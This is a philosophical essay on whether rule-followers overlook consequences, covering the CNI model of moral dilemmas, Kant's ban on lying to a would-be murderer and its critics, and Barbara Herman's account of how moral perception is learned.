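Even if the attention account is right, rule-followers may still overlook consequences outside the laboratory, where nobody reads them a list of five numbers. A dam operator with a rule against destroying species will probably ask first whether opening the dam would break it, and that question focuses her on the difference between some harm and none. The numbers may matter a great deal to her once she considers them, but her rule does not prompt her to do so.

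Bartels (2008) found a similar effect of context. When participants judged a harmful decision by itself, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules. When they judged two options side by side, their approval depended on the total harm, and whether an option did harm or allowed it made no difference.

Tanner and Medin (2004), in a paper also called *Protected Values*, even found that protected values were associated with a preference for acting, because people with such values more often felt a duty to protect the environment than to leave it alone. Describing the same outcomes in positive or negative terms changed the choices of people with few protected values but not those of people with strong ones. This seems to favour firm values, since a slanted description can hide what matters, but a person who decides by her rule alone would also be unmoved by the wording,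 because she would not need to consider the outcomes at all.

### Four versions of one dilemma

Much of the research on moral judgement uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or, in another version, pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Researchers usually label people who refuse to intervene "deontological" and people who agree to "utilitarian". *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) explains why these labels are unreliable. Someone who would push the man may care a lot about the five or very little about him, which is probably why people with psychopathic traits so often give the "utilitarian" answer. Someone who refuses may have a rule against killing, or may just dislike intervening in anything.

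To separate these possibilities, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, developed the CNI model, which estimates how far people's answers depend on consequences (C), moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Each dilemma has four versions. In one dilemma, the participant runs a hospital in a developing country where a foreign student has caught a rare virus. Two versions ask whether to give her a drug that will stop the virus spreading but kill her. The other two ask whether to take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment she needs to survive, although this may spread the virus. In each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one version and causes severe stomach cramps in the other.

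The percentages below are invented, and show how many participants might say yes to each version.

| | The virus is deadly | The virus causes cramps |
|---|---|---|
| **Give the student the lethal drug?** (a norm forbids it) | 40% | 15% |
| **Send her home for treatment?** (a norm requires it) | 60% | 85% |

A person who cared only about consequences would give her the drug and refuse to send her home if the virus was deadly, but would withhold the drug and send her home if it caused cramps. A rigid rule-keeper would never give her the drug and would always send her home, even at the risk of killing children. Someone who hated intervening would do neither in any version. In the footbridge case, the rule-keeper and the person who hates intervening would give the same answer.

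In the model, an answer follows the consequences with probability C. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The probability of giving the drug is therefore C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) when the virus is deadly, and (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) when it causes cramps.

Subtracting one from the other leaves C, which in the table is 40% minus 15%, or 0.25. The row about sending her home gives the same figure. N comes from the two versions in which the consequences count against acting, where 60% would send her home and 15% would give her the drug. The 45-point difference equals (1 − C) × N, so N is 0.6. The remaining 30% of answers follow neither consequences nor norms, and half of them are yes, so I is 0.5. Real answers never fit this neatly, so researchers use the values that come closest.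 If the two rows gave very different figures for C, the model would fit badly.

### What the model has found

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies that used the model, with 16,532 participants. Several results count against the idea that people who care about norms must neglect consequences. People with stronger psychopathic traits were less sensitive to both norms and consequences. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection, a tendency to think a problem through, were more sensitive to both, and the link was stronger for norms.

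*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports experiments in which people who thought about their reasons before answering became more sensitive to norms. This is hard to reconcile with the dual-process model, on which deontological judgements come from quick emotional reactions and utilitarian ones from deliberate calculation. If the model were right, the people who stick to norms should mostly be those who have not stopped to think.

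The findings on religion give critics of rules a little support. Religious people tend to reject the utilitarian answer to the trolley problem. Contrary to what researchers had assumed, those in the pooled studies did not care more about norms. They were somewhat less sensitive to consequences (a correlation of −.18), but that result just missed statistical significance.

In four experiments with 1,100 British participants, people were less sensitive to consequences when a story described what "might" happen instead of what "will" happen, but they did not become reliably more sensitive to norms. Most real decisions involve this sort of uncertainty about outcomes.

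All these answers are about imaginary situations, and they depend on the question. When asked what they would do rather than what was acceptable, participants were less sensitive to norms and more inclined to do nothing. Two studies, of 273 and 270 Americans, measured behaviour. Participants predicted 70 coin tosses and reported their own scores, so they could easily lie. In one study the best scores won a bonus, and in the other each correct guess earned ten cents for charity. People who were more sensitive to norms lied less in both. Sensitivity to consequences did not predict lying for charity, though ten cents a guess may have been too little to tempt anyone.

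The measures of C and N are fairly stable. When American participants took the test twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at .81 for consequences and .84 for norms, but only .41 for inaction.

### Objections to the model

*Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) criticised the model, as have other psychologists. One complaint is that participants often disagree with the researchers about which option has better results or which norm applies. Defenders reply that the model describes patterns in people's answers and makes no claim about what they were thinking. An answer can conform to a norm that the person didn't have in mind. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the model much less useful for deciding whether rule-followers are blind to consequences. A low C could mean that people overlooked the consequences, or that they thought the virus was less dangerous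 than the researchers did.

Critics also point out that the model relies on "perverse responses", answers that go against both the norm and the consequences. In the invented table, 15% of participants would give a student a lethal drug to spare other people stomach cramps. Gawronski and Ng dislike the label and argue that such answers can come from a dislike of intervening or from indifference to morality. But they concede that the model cannot reliably estimate the preference for inaction without such answers.

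The order of the branches is also arbitrary, since the norm could just as easily come before the consequences. Defenders of the model reanalysed all the data from the original paper with the order reversed, and every result held up. They now recommend dropping one of the original dilemmas, about an abduction, because people's answers to it did not reliably depend on the norm. That leaves eleven dilemmas in four versions each.

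Researchers also disagree about whether one number can represent both norms that forbid an act and norms that require one. When participants could skip dilemmas, norms that required action had more influence than norms that forbade it. This was surprising, because people generally think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the option to skip distorted the results, since norms and consequences conflicted in 74% of the skipped dilemmas.

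### Jumping the queue

Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues studied a familiar rule, that people should wait their turn in a queue. They described people who wanted to go straight to the front for various reasons, and asked participants whether this was acceptable. Participants did not treat the rule as absolute, and their answers depended on the circumstances. Joseph Kwon, Levine and colleagues have since studied two ways people might reach such a judgement. They might work out how much the people in the queue would lose, or ask what would happen if everyone with the same excuse did the same thing.

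Suppose a customer in a café has dropped her spoon and wants another, while the man behind her is in a hurry and wants to order lunch for six. The rule about queues, taken literally, applies to both. Someone who lets only the woman skip the queue must have some idea of what queues are for. Participants in the queue experiments judge whether someone may break a rule, unlike participants in the experiments on the restaurant's dog ban.

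Participants in a queue experiment know why each person wants to jump the queue because the researchers tell them, whereas in a real queue somebody would have to ask. In the dam and virus stories, too, the researchers decide which facts matter and include them. The answers therefore mainly show how much weight people give to facts they already have.

To measure noticing, an experimenter would have to leave an important fact where people could find it and record who looked. Participants could play the hospital clerk with the waiting list, but have a button that opens each patient's file. Some would have a strict rule and others would be allowed to make exceptions. If the clerks with the strict rule opened the files less often before deciding, that would be evidence for the blindness charge, even if both groups removed the same patients.

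## Kant's ban on lying to a would-be murderer

Critics who want an example of a rule kept despite terrible consequences usually choose Kant's essay on lying. A man who means to kill your friend asks whether the friend is in your house, and he will not let you go without a yes or a no. Kant says you must not lie to him. Some readers take this as proof that his whole theory is wrong. Others blame Kant himself, who was 73 when he wrote the essay. H. J. Paton thought he wrote it "in a bad temper in his old age". To judge between these views, one needs to know two of the tests Kant proposed for any action.

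### Universal law and humanity

Kant stated the categorical imperative in several ways. One version, the formula of universal law, works as a procedure. A person first states her maxim, including the circumstances, the act and its purpose. She then imagines that everyone in those circumstances does the same thing for the same purpose, as if by a law of nature. If the maxim contradicts itself in that world, she must not act on it.

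Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* applies the test to a man who needs money. He knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay. If everyone in need made such promises, lenders would laugh at the promises, and he could not get the money. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, calls this a practical contradiction, because universal practice would stop the act from serving its purpose. On her reading, the man is making an exception of himself, since his promise works only because most people don't do the same. It doesn't matter that a world without trust would be unpleasant.

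A maxim that fails in this way breaches what Kant calls a perfect duty, which requires or forbids a particular act. Other maxims describe a possible world that nobody could rationally will, such as one in which people never help each other. These breach an imperfect duty, which sets a goal but leaves open how much to do for it. Perfect duties take priority. Since lying seems to breach a perfect duty and rescuing a friend falls under an imperfect one, the procedure appears to forbid the lie however much danger the friend is in.

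The second test is the formula of humanity, which requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard takes this to rule out any act to which the other person could not possibly assent. An act does not fail the test just because the other person would dislike it. A lender who sees through the false promise and hands over the money anyway has made a gift, or pretended to accept the promise, but she has not accepted it, because nobody can knowingly accept a false promise. Every lie likewise depends on the listener's ignorance, so every lie is wrong on this test.

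### The exchange of 1797

In 1796, the French politician and writer Benjamin Constant argued in a pamphlet that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. As evidence, he cited an unnamed "German philosopher" who supposedly held that it would be a crime to lie to murderers who asked whether the friend they were pursuing was hiding in your house. Constant proposed that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, because there are no duties where there are no rights, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

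A German translation followed the next year, with a note by Karl Friedrich Cramer naming Kant as the philosopher. According to Wood's (1996) introduction to *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, Kant granted that he had said this "somewhere or other" and set out to refute Constant.

Kant's reply, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), takes up the hardest version of the case, in which the householder cannot avoid saying yes or no and the pursuer unjustly forces him to speak. Kant rejects the idea of a "right to the truth" because it treats truth as a possession that one can grant to some people and refuse to others. He concedes that a lie would not wrong the murderer, but he thinks it would wrong people in general. The liar does what he can to stop people from believing declarations, and if nobody believed them, all rights that rest on contracts would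 lose their force. Kant concludes that a lie always injures mankind, even if it injures no individual, because it "vitiates the source of justice".

Kant distinguishes between harming someone and wronging him. A truthful answer may harm the friend, but Kant calls this an accident, since the householder was not free to answer otherwise. A liar, however, is responsible for everything that follows. Kant imagines that the friend has slipped out of the house unnoticed. If the householder truthfully says that he believes the friend is inside, the murderer may start searching, and neighbours may catch him. If the householder lies and says the friend is out, the murderer may leave, meet the friend outside and kill him, and a court could then hold the householder responsible for the death.

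This story is a poor guide to the risks. If, to invent a figure, the friend is still inside in 95 of 100 such cases, a lie that the murderer believes protects him in those 95 and endangers him in at most 5. In those 95 cases, telling the truth exposes him to the murderer unless the neighbours intervene in time. But Kant is assigning responsibility, not estimating chances, and he thinks that people who tell the truth are never to blame for what others do with it.

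### An old example and a borrowed argument

Jens Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, reports that neither Kant nor Constant invented the case, which was a stock exercise in academic debates long before 1797. The *Introduction* to his book *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie* (2025) traces it back to the Bible, where Rahab hides two Israelite spies in Jericho and tells the king's soldiers that they have already gone.

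Augustine told of a bishop called Firmus, who was hiding a fugitive from the emperor's messengers and said, even under torture, that he would neither lie nor betray the man. Augustine then considered a harder case, in which the pursuers ask about one particular place and refusing to answer would give it away. He suggested saying, "I know where he is but I will never point it out." By the eighteenth century, most writers were less strict. Samuel Johnson thought that a man might mislead a murderer because he already had an obligation not to betray the victim.

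Timmermann also found that Kant had not published an absolute ban on lying in such emergencies before Constant and Cramer accused him of holding one. In his lectures of the 1770s, Kant had allowed some untruths in extreme cases. This leaves open whom Constant had in mind. Wood (2011), in *Kant and the right to lie reviewed essay*, suggests that Constant adapted one of Kant's own examples, in which a servant says that his master is not at home and the master slips away to commit a crime. But Kant published that example in 1797, after Constant's pamphlet. Ivashchenko (2026), in *Kant and the Lie as a Threat to Human Epistemic and Moral Autonomy*, argues that Constant meant Johann David Michaelis, a theologian at Göttingen.

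Michaelis is a good candidate, because he had already used the argument about contracts in 1750. Timmermann thinks that Kant revived it to have a reply to Constant, and calls the argument "woefully inadequate philosophically". In the most notorious passage of his ethics, Kant was therefore using another man's example and an argument at least 47 years old to respond to a charge based on nothing he had published. This does not excuse him, since he accepted the charge and defended the ban.

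The case is usually called the "murderer at the door", but neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door. The pursuer traditionally arrives with a weapon in his hand. In a children's story of 1792, a captain storms into the room with his sword drawn, looking for a servant he thinks has stolen his dog. Christian Wolff, whose ethics Michaelis was attacking, held that people are sometimes obliged to mislead an enemy who is chasing someone with a drawn sword. Ivashchenko notes that the sword is missing from the 1720 edition that Timmermann cites but appears in later ones. The sword matters because at least one modern defence of lying to the murderer assumes that he conceals his purpose.

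### A wrong with no victim

Kant's argument concerns duties of right, which govern people's outward dealings with one another and which a state could in principle enforce. Duties of virtue, which nobody can enforce, concern such things as a person's motives and what she owes to herself. Kant condemns lying under both. In his account of virtue, liars degrade themselves whatever the lie does to others, but in the essay he sets that argument aside in a footnote and writes about contracts, courts and liability.

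The restriction makes the ban harder to defend. In a book on right published in January 1797, Kant had said that people may tell others "untrue and insincere" things, since it is up to the listeners whether to believe them. Varden (2010) explains in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door* that, on this view, a lie wrongs a particular person only when it takes something that belongs to her, such as her reputation or, in a fraudulent contract, her property. The murderer has no claim to the householder's information, so the lie takes nothing that belongs to him.

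Kant therefore needs a kind of wrong that has no particular victim, which he calls a formal wrong. He applies the same idea to people who refuse to leave the state of nature, a condition without common laws or courts. Even if they don't injure each other, he thinks they do wrong "in the highest degree" because they reject the only arrangement under which anyone's rights could be secure. He claims that a lie also attacks that arrangement.

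This is hard to believe as a prediction about public confidence, since nobody would stop signing contracts on hearing that a householder had misled a murderer. Wood replies that Kant was describing what a system of rights requires, not making a prediction. Such a system needs some statements on which everyone may rely, so it cannot consistently permit people to falsify them.

But the permission could be narrow, and the law already has something similar. Adam Smith thought it would be "the most ridiculous of all absurdities" for a judge to enforce a traveller's promise of money to a highwayman, made to save his life. Courts can disregard promises made under threat without casting doubt on ordinary contracts. Kant objects that exceptions destroy the universality of a principle, but "be truthful unless someone unjustly forces you to speak" applies to everyone just as "be truthful" does. He needs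 to explain why contracts would lose their force in a society that accepted the longer principle, and he doesn't.

### Korsgaard's two levels

Korsgaard tries to repair Kant's ethics as a whole and pays less attention to his argument about contracts. She thinks the formula of universal law and the formula of humanity disagree about the murderer. She assumes that the murderer hides his purpose, since he could hardly expect help otherwise. Even if everyone lied to murderers and he knew it, he might still believe the householder, because he would think the householder didn't recognize him as a murderer. The lie would still work, so it passes the test of universal law. The formula of humanity condemns it, as it condemns every lie.

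Korsgaard explains the conflict with a two-level theory modelled on John Rawls's account of justice, which has one set of principles for a society where everyone complies and another for less fortunate conditions. The formula of humanity describes how people should treat each other when nobody is trying to exploit their goodness. When people face evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and they may depart from it. The formula of universal law has no exceptions at either level. So the householder may lie, and she thinks a good person would. He has a duty to help his friend, and he owes it to himself not to let a murderer use his honesty as a tool. He may still reasonably regret having had to lie.

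She prefers this to the common advice to break a rule when the consequences of keeping it are "very bad". That advice leaves people to guess how bad is bad enough, and makes it hard to explain why slightly bad consequences are not also a sufficient reason.

Timmermann objects that defences of this type make the permission to lie depend on the murderer's dishonesty. If we may lie to a murderer who pretends to be a friend of the family, it would be strange if we could not lie to one who arrives brandishing a sword. Korsgaard saw the problem and addressed it in a footnote. If the murderer announces his purpose, her argument from universal law no longer applies, and the householder should refuse to answer. If the murderer then tries to force an answer out of him, the householder may lie in self-defence, just as he may use force.

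The footnote's verdict is sensible but hard to reconcile with the theory. Korsgaard says that nobody may ever breach the formula of universal law, so the lie to the swordsman has to pass that test too. If every householder at swordpoint denied that his friend was inside, pursuers would learn to ignore the denial. A householder who lied to send the swordsman away would then fail, and his maxim would contradict itself. One who lied only to avoid giving his friend away would succeed, because an answer that everybody gives carries no information. Whether the lie is permissible therefore seems to depend on which purpose his maxim includes, even though the lie is the same.

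Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, argues that if it were a law of nature that people lie to murderers, the lie would fail even when the murderer hides his purpose. The murderer knows that he is a murderer, so he could work out that the householder was lying, whatever the householder believed. Korsgaard's argument therefore needs a different maxim, "lie to people you believe to be murderers", and Pruss denies that people act on maxims of that kind. For example, someone who values wisdom wants to learn from the wise, and has no special interest in learning from people she merely thinks are wise.

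In Pruss's imaginary world, people infallibly lie even to murderers whom they take for postmen. He accepts this strange result because a law of nature need not work through anyone's intentions. Whoever is right, the test has a serious weakness because a friend's life can depend on whether the maxim includes the words "you believe".

Korsgaard gives a case that shows what her first argument depends on. A man pretends to be conducting a survey, but is really a philanthropist looking for people who deserve his money. A householder who knows this could get some of the money by lying. Since the philanthropist is deceiving him, the argument permits this lie too. Korsgaard accepts this result, but adds that there is no good reason to tell the lie, unlike in the murderer's case. So the questioner's deceit makes the lie permissible, and the friend's danger matters only as a reason to tell it.

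### Legal readings

Varden thinks critics have mistaken the subject of the essay. On her reading, Kant asks how a court should treat a householder whose answer affects what a murderer does. The court cannot punish him for telling the truth, because then anyone who ran into a stranger's house would gain a legal right to have the owner lie for him. A householder who lies has chosen to take part, so he is liable if the lie goes wrong. Similarly, someone who gives a stranger false directions is partly responsible if the stranger follows them into a dangerous district and is robbed.

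She also replies to critics who replace the murderer with a Nazi officer looking for Jews. Kant thought citizens owe the truth to a legitimate public authority, but the Nazi regime was not one, because it denied many people any rights at all. Under its rule there was no system of rights left for a lie to undermine, and nobody had a duty to be truthful to its officers.

Varden makes good sense of Kant's remarks about liability, and most people would agree that the law should not punish a terrified householder for telling the truth. But the outcome charge is about what he should do, and he can do something terrible without being legally liable for it. It is also odd to say that he stays out of the affair by telling a murderer where to look. And on Varden's reading, someone hiding a fugitive may lie to the agents of a murderous state but does wrong by lying to a lone killer in a well-governed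 one.

Timmermann gives a further reason why restricting the ban to right does not rescue Kant. A lie that right forbids is morally impermissible overall, and Kant's account of virtue is just as strict about lying.

Wood thinks the ban covers much less than people suppose. He argues that for Kant, a "declaration" is a statement on which others are entitled to rely, such as testimony under oath or a term in a contract. Only a false declaration is a lie in the strict sense, and other untruths may be innocent. A would-be murderer is not normally entitled to a declaration from anyone. If he extorts one by force, a false answer is a "necessary lie", which Kant sometimes permitted in his lectures. The ban then applies only to declarations that a householder cannot avoid making and that are not extorted by force, and Wood doubts that anyone facing a murderer would ever have to make one.

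Kant's essay counts against Wood's reading. Kant writes of a person who "unjustly compels me to speak", and still says that a false answer wrongs people in general. Wood's evidence for a gentler Kant comes largely from the lectures, but Sánchez Polo (2026), in *Between formal wrongs and fatal truths*, a review of Timmermann's book, reports that by 1797 Kant had given up the lectures' distinction between lies and mere untruths. Wood does admit that Kant let Constant assume that a murderer could be entitled to a declaration. On Wood's reading, Kant had a reasonable principle and accepted an example that did not fit it.

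Wood offers a better example, in which a prosecutor asks a witness under oath a question whose truthful answer will help to convict the witness's innocent friend. Wood would tell the truth unless the trial were a sham. He points out that no jury should believe a witness who swears to tell the truth except when he thinks lying would lead to a fairer result. Kant's argument works far better here, because the court can function only if it can rely on what witnesses say. But an innocent person may still go to prison, and Wood calls the predicament deeply troubling.

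Wood also makes the familiar point that people abuse exceptions to excuse themselves, and he says politicians are worse about this than children. His evidence is mostly American political scandals, which give little reason to doubt the judgment of a householder who can see the would-be murderer's sword.

### Fichte's third answer

J. G. Fichte, a younger German philosopher, discussed the case in his *System of Ethics* (1798) without relying on Kant's essay. In his version, the pursuer has a drawn sword. Fichte denies that the householder must either tell the truth or lie. He thinks the householder should say that he owes the man no answer, that the man seems to intend something evil and should give it up of his own free will, and that otherwise he will defend the victim at the risk of his own life. Fichte thinks that philosophers who see no alternative to lying are afraid for themselves.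 They assume that the pursuer will turn on them, and ignore the possibility that resistance might startle him into calming down.

In *Getting at the Root of Evil*, Nisenbaum (2025) gives a qualified defence of Fichte's view that the householder should challenge the murderer rather than lie to him. According to Fichte, morality aims at the full development of everyone's capacity to reflect and choose, including the murderer's. A challenge appeals to his judgement, which a lie would bypass. Fichte believed that people do evil because they fail to reflect, so the householder should try to make the man stop and think. Nisenbaum imagines a pursuer enraged over an unpaid debt, who might calm down and agree to a repayment plan.

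This would sometimes work. In the children's story, the householder wins the captain over while the servant hides in a locked wardrobe, and nobody gets hurt. Nisenbaum admits that the same advice looks hopelessly naive when the visitor is a Nazi officer. She replies by comparing Fichte's diagnosis with Arendt's claim, which historians dispute, that Eichmann did not think. Even if the diagnosis is right, a householder could hardly cure an officer of thoughtlessness in a few minutes while soldiers search the rooms.

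Fichte also believed in a moral order of the world in which good can never come from evil, and readers who don't share that belief have less reason to be as confident as he is. He also doesn't solve Kant's problem, because he drops Kant's condition that the householder must answer yes or no. And if the householder is too frail to fight, his refusal to answer may reveal where to search, as Augustine noticed.

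Still, Fichte expects the householder to notice more than Kant expects him to. The householder has to consider the pursuer's state of mind, the chance of changing it and whether his own fear is making the lie look unavoidable. This reverses the usual charge of moral blindness, because Fichte accuses those who would break the rule of failing to see the alternatives.

### What the householder knows

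Kant's householder overlooks nothing important. He knows what the pursuer intends and, as far as anyone could, where the friend is. Kant discusses the friend's possible death at some length before dismissing it as a harm rather than a wrong. The case therefore strongly supports the outcome charge against absolutism, but only weakly supports the charge of moral blindness. The householder is like the school secretary who sees that the child has a fever and still refuses to hand her over.

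One passage in the essay comes close to recommending moral blindness. Kant says that a man who is asked whether he means to tell the truth, and who first wants to consider possible exceptions, is already potentially a liar. This resembles the ban on reopening settled questions that Hatzistavrou found in Raz. A householder who accepted Kant's view would not ask whether his situation was an exception, and so would have less reason to look for facts that might make it one.

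But the householder could still look for another way to save his friend. According to Sánchez Polo, Timmermann thinks that a virtuous person would not treat lying as a real option and would concentrate on protecting the friend while remaining truthful. He might give a true but misleading answer, a device casuists had long studied. Ruling out the lie could make him more resourceful, or he could waste the few seconds he has searching for an alternative. Kant's example cannot show which is more likely, because Kant stipulated that the householder must answer yes or no.

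## How Kantian ethics trains an agent to notice

Kant's householder knows from the start that he is talking to a would-be murderer, but most people have to work out what kind of situation they are in. The most direct Kantian reply to the charge of moral blindness is that noticing what matters comes before applying Kant's test and has to be learned.

### One act, many descriptions

This point began as an objection to Kant. In the 1950s the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who pumps poisoned water into a house full of Nazis. His act can be described as moving his arm, operating a pump, topping up the water supply or poisoning the people inside. As Vaccarino Bremner (2022) explains in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, everyone could move their arms without contradiction, but a law that everyone poisons people would fail Kant's test. The verdict therefore depends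 on which description the man picks, and Anscombe thought this made the test useless.

Onora O'Neill, a leading Kantian, replies that appraising a situation is only preparation for deciding what to do. Someone who notices bullying still has to choose whether to step in. Vaccarino Bremner answers that someone who sees bullying where another person sees teasing already has a good idea of the right response. Barbara Herman conceded that people do not learn from the categorical imperative which facts to put into their maxims, and argued that they learn this from their upbringing.

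### Rules of moral salience

In a 1985 article, *The Practice of Moral Judgment*, Herman called what people learn in this way "rules of moral salience". Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, gives their form as "x is morally salient", where x is some ordinary feature of an act, such as being a lie or ending a life. A person who has learned such a rule notices the feature, includes it in her maxim and tests the maxim.

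Herman insists that rules of salience are not duties. A dentist who has learned that pain matters has to take it into account, but he can still drill. His maxim passes Kant's test because he hurts the patient only to treat her, with her agreement. These rules also vary between cultures, whereas Kant thought that the moral law binds every rational being. Two people who grew up noticing different things can therefore apply Kant's test correctly and reach different verdicts.

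Suppose a hospital doctor needs blood for his research. A patient comes in for a routine test, and he could fill an extra tube without telling her.

| | He has learned that a patient's mistaken belief matters | He has not learned this |
|---|---|---|
| **What he notices** | She is holding out her arm because she thinks all the blood is for her own treatment. | The needle is already in, and an extra tube will do her no harm. |
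| **His maxim** | When I need blood for research, I will get it by letting patients think it is for their treatment. | When I need blood for research, I will fill an extra tube during a routine test. |
| **If every doctor did this** | Patients would know about the practice, so doctors could no longer rely on their mistake. | Laboratories would have plenty of blood. |
| **Verdict** | Wrong | Permissible |

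Both doctors would take the same blood from the same patient. The second isn't fooling himself, and repeating the moral test more carefully would probably give him the same answer. He might do better if he imagined how patients would react to learning about the practice, but he probably wouldn't think to do that unless he already cared what they believed.

Herman also hopes that testing maxims will improve people's perception. Someone who understands that deceit is wrong because it takes over another person's decisions knows what to look out for. But a mistake in the theory can then become a blind spot. *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* criticises Herman for grouping a threat at gunpoint with deception as attempts to control the victim's will. The violence is what makes the threat so disturbing, and someone who learned about coercion from Herman's account might give it too little attention.

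### Learning what a rule is for

In *Moral Literacy*, a pair of lectures, Herman (1997) compares moral education with learning to read. This education begins when a child grasps that people differ from things and have claims on her. At first she follows rules as a beginner follows recipes. An experienced cook can do without recipes, but Herman thinks an adult still needs shared moral concepts, because she has to justify her actions to the people they affect. As the child matures, she learns what each rule protects, and so what she would lose by breaking it.

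Herman agrees with the critics that people can follow rules in a way that "blocks attention to relevant detail". She discusses an American school that suspended a six-year-old boy for kissing a classmate in the playground. Many people responded by mocking the whole idea of sexual harassment. She thinks both reactions were ways of avoiding an uncomfortable subject, and that frightened people often adopt rigid rules to protect themselves from blame.

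Her treatment of lying differs greatly from the one in Kant's essay. She rejects both a strict ban and deciding each case as it comes, because neither captures why truthfulness matters. She prefers a presumption in favour of telling the truth, based on the fact that people depend on each other's word. Someone who keeps that reason in mind knows to look, in each case, for who is relying on her and for what.

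People can also learn to notice more by getting involved. Herman describes someone who at first sees only that another person is in pain and asks how she can help. Because she is prepared to do whatever is necessary, she hears about the abuse and neglect behind the pain, and this may change her view of what would help. But in some cases, such as sorting casualties after a disaster, a doctor has to learn to ignore facts that would normally matter.

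Herman describes what an upbringing would have to provide, but she gives no evidence here that people raised this way notice more. She admits that most people's upbringing falls short, yet she still holds them responsible for much of what they miss. A driver with a blind spot over her right shoulder has "a task, not an excuse", and must turn her head further or adjust her mirrors. A man whose parents were cruel to him may be cruel to the people closest to him without seeing it. After enough complaints he ought to recognise the pattern, and even if he can't change his character, he can learn which situations to avoid.

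### Maxims that nobody has put into words

If upbringing determines what people notice, it also affects what they are doing, at least on Kant's view of action. In *Rethinking our Maxims*, Brewer (2001) points out that Kantians usually believe both that a maxim is a principle the agent consciously affirms and that nothing counts as an action, or is open to moral assessment, unless it has a maxim.

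These beliefs are hard to combine. Imagine a manager who interrupts women in meetings and lets men finish. He has never affirmed a principle of doing so, and would be embarrassed to hear it stated. If maxims must be conscious, he has no maxim of interrupting women, and nobody can criticise him for acting on one. Brewer thinks that requiring maxims to be conscious leaves out far too much of what people do. He concludes that people need not consciously affirm their maxims, which depend on how socialisation has shaped their emotions and desires. On this view, the manager's maxim depends partly on whose opinions he finds boring.

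This also changes what a virtue is. Kant described virtue as the moral strength of a person's maxims, which suggests that a virtuous person does her duty whatever she feels. On Brewer's account, her characteristic feelings partly determine what her maxims are, and so how much praise she deserves. The doctor's impatience with patients' questions, for example, would be a moral fault even on days when he did nothing wrong.

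Brewer's argument makes it harder to pass Kant's test by choosing a convenient description. If the doctor would be annoyed to find that the patient knew about the extra tube, her ignorance is probably part of his maxim, however he would state it. But the test also becomes harder to use, because he may not know what his maxim is. Brewer also acknowledges that, since other people shaped the doctor's feelings, it is less clear how far he is to blame for them.

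Herman's later work also connects character with what an agent considers. Martin (2007), reviewing Herman's book *Moral Literacy*, uses herself as an example. She is a vegetarian who sometimes craves a chicken tamale, but she doesn't weigh the craving against her principles when she plans dinner. At most she looks for something vegetarian with a similar texture. On this view, a good character keeps some desires from becoming options. This differs from moral blindness because she leaves out her own desire, not a fact about someone else.

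### Duties that leave room for judgement

Some of Kant's duties give people a reason to notice what others need. Beneficence, an imperfect duty, requires a person to make other people's happiness one of her ends, and she can't seriously pursue that end without finding out who needs help. She can obey a ban on lying, by contrast, without finding out anything about her neighbours. But since an imperfect duty leaves open how much to do, someone who would rather not know about her neighbours' troubles can tell herself that she is doing enough.

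Herman (2024), in *Duty and Deontology*, criticises modern deontologists for treating duties as "one and done". On their view, an agent facing a set of options asks which of them she must take or avoid, and then has no more moral thinking to do until she faces another set. The conscientious rule-keeper whom critics accuse of moral blindness thinks this way. Herman wants to return to an older Kantian idea of duty as a value-based principle that guides deliberation.

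In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second half of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant wrote that the latitude in imperfect duties raises questions that only judgement can settle. Judgement supplies a more specific maxim for the case, and one can always ask for a further principle about how to apply that maxim.

Kant also added "casuistical questions" to his accounts of particular duties, and left many of them open. Does a man bitten by a mad dog do wrong if he kills himself for fear of harming others? Is it a lie to end a letter with "your obedient servant"? After discussing beneficence, an imperfect duty, Kant asked how much of one's means one should give away, although Vaccarino Bremner says that he attached such questions only to perfect duties, such as those against suicide and lying. Kant saw the questions as practice in seeking the truth and recommended trying them on a class of children.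 Unlike the casuists, he offered no method for answering them.

### Can rules cover everything that matters?

Particularists doubt that anyone could write down what a perceptive person notices. Dancy gives the example of pain. Causing pain is wrong, but not if it is a legal punishment for a crime, and it is wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person. Each new fact reverses the judgement, and no list of such facts is ever complete.

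This is a stronger argument against fixed duties than against Herman's rules. The bare rule that pain matters survives all three steps. But her rules would also need to include punishment and innocence, and Tsu argues that such a list could never be long enough. The colour of a man's shoelaces normally has no moral importance, but it does if he has promised his girlfriend to wear yellow ones on their date. Doing something on a Tuesday matters if that is the day of the funeral of a friend who died saving your life. Almost anything can become salient, and a human mind can hold only a finite number of rules.

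Herman could reply that the rule about promises already covers the shoelaces. Tsu objects that having the rule does not guarantee noticing, since a man who sincerely cares about his promises might still forget the laces after a long day's work. That is true, but the rule can still help people notice. The number of possible promises is not a difficulty either, since a single rule can cover any number of cases, just as one rule for adding covers every sum. Tsu's more serious claim is that people may notice such things without any rule, through a sensitivity they acquire by growing up in a particular way of life. He takes this idea from the philosopher John McDowell.

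In *The Importance of Moral Rules and Principles* (2007), Thomas Hill, a Kantian, agrees with particularists that nobody could codify morality so as to settle every conceivable case. But he thinks they stop explaining too soon. If Robin's suffering is a reason to help her, it makes sense to ask why, and what it has in common with other good reasons. Hill thinks the answer has to appeal to general principles, even if the person who helps Robin never thinks about them.

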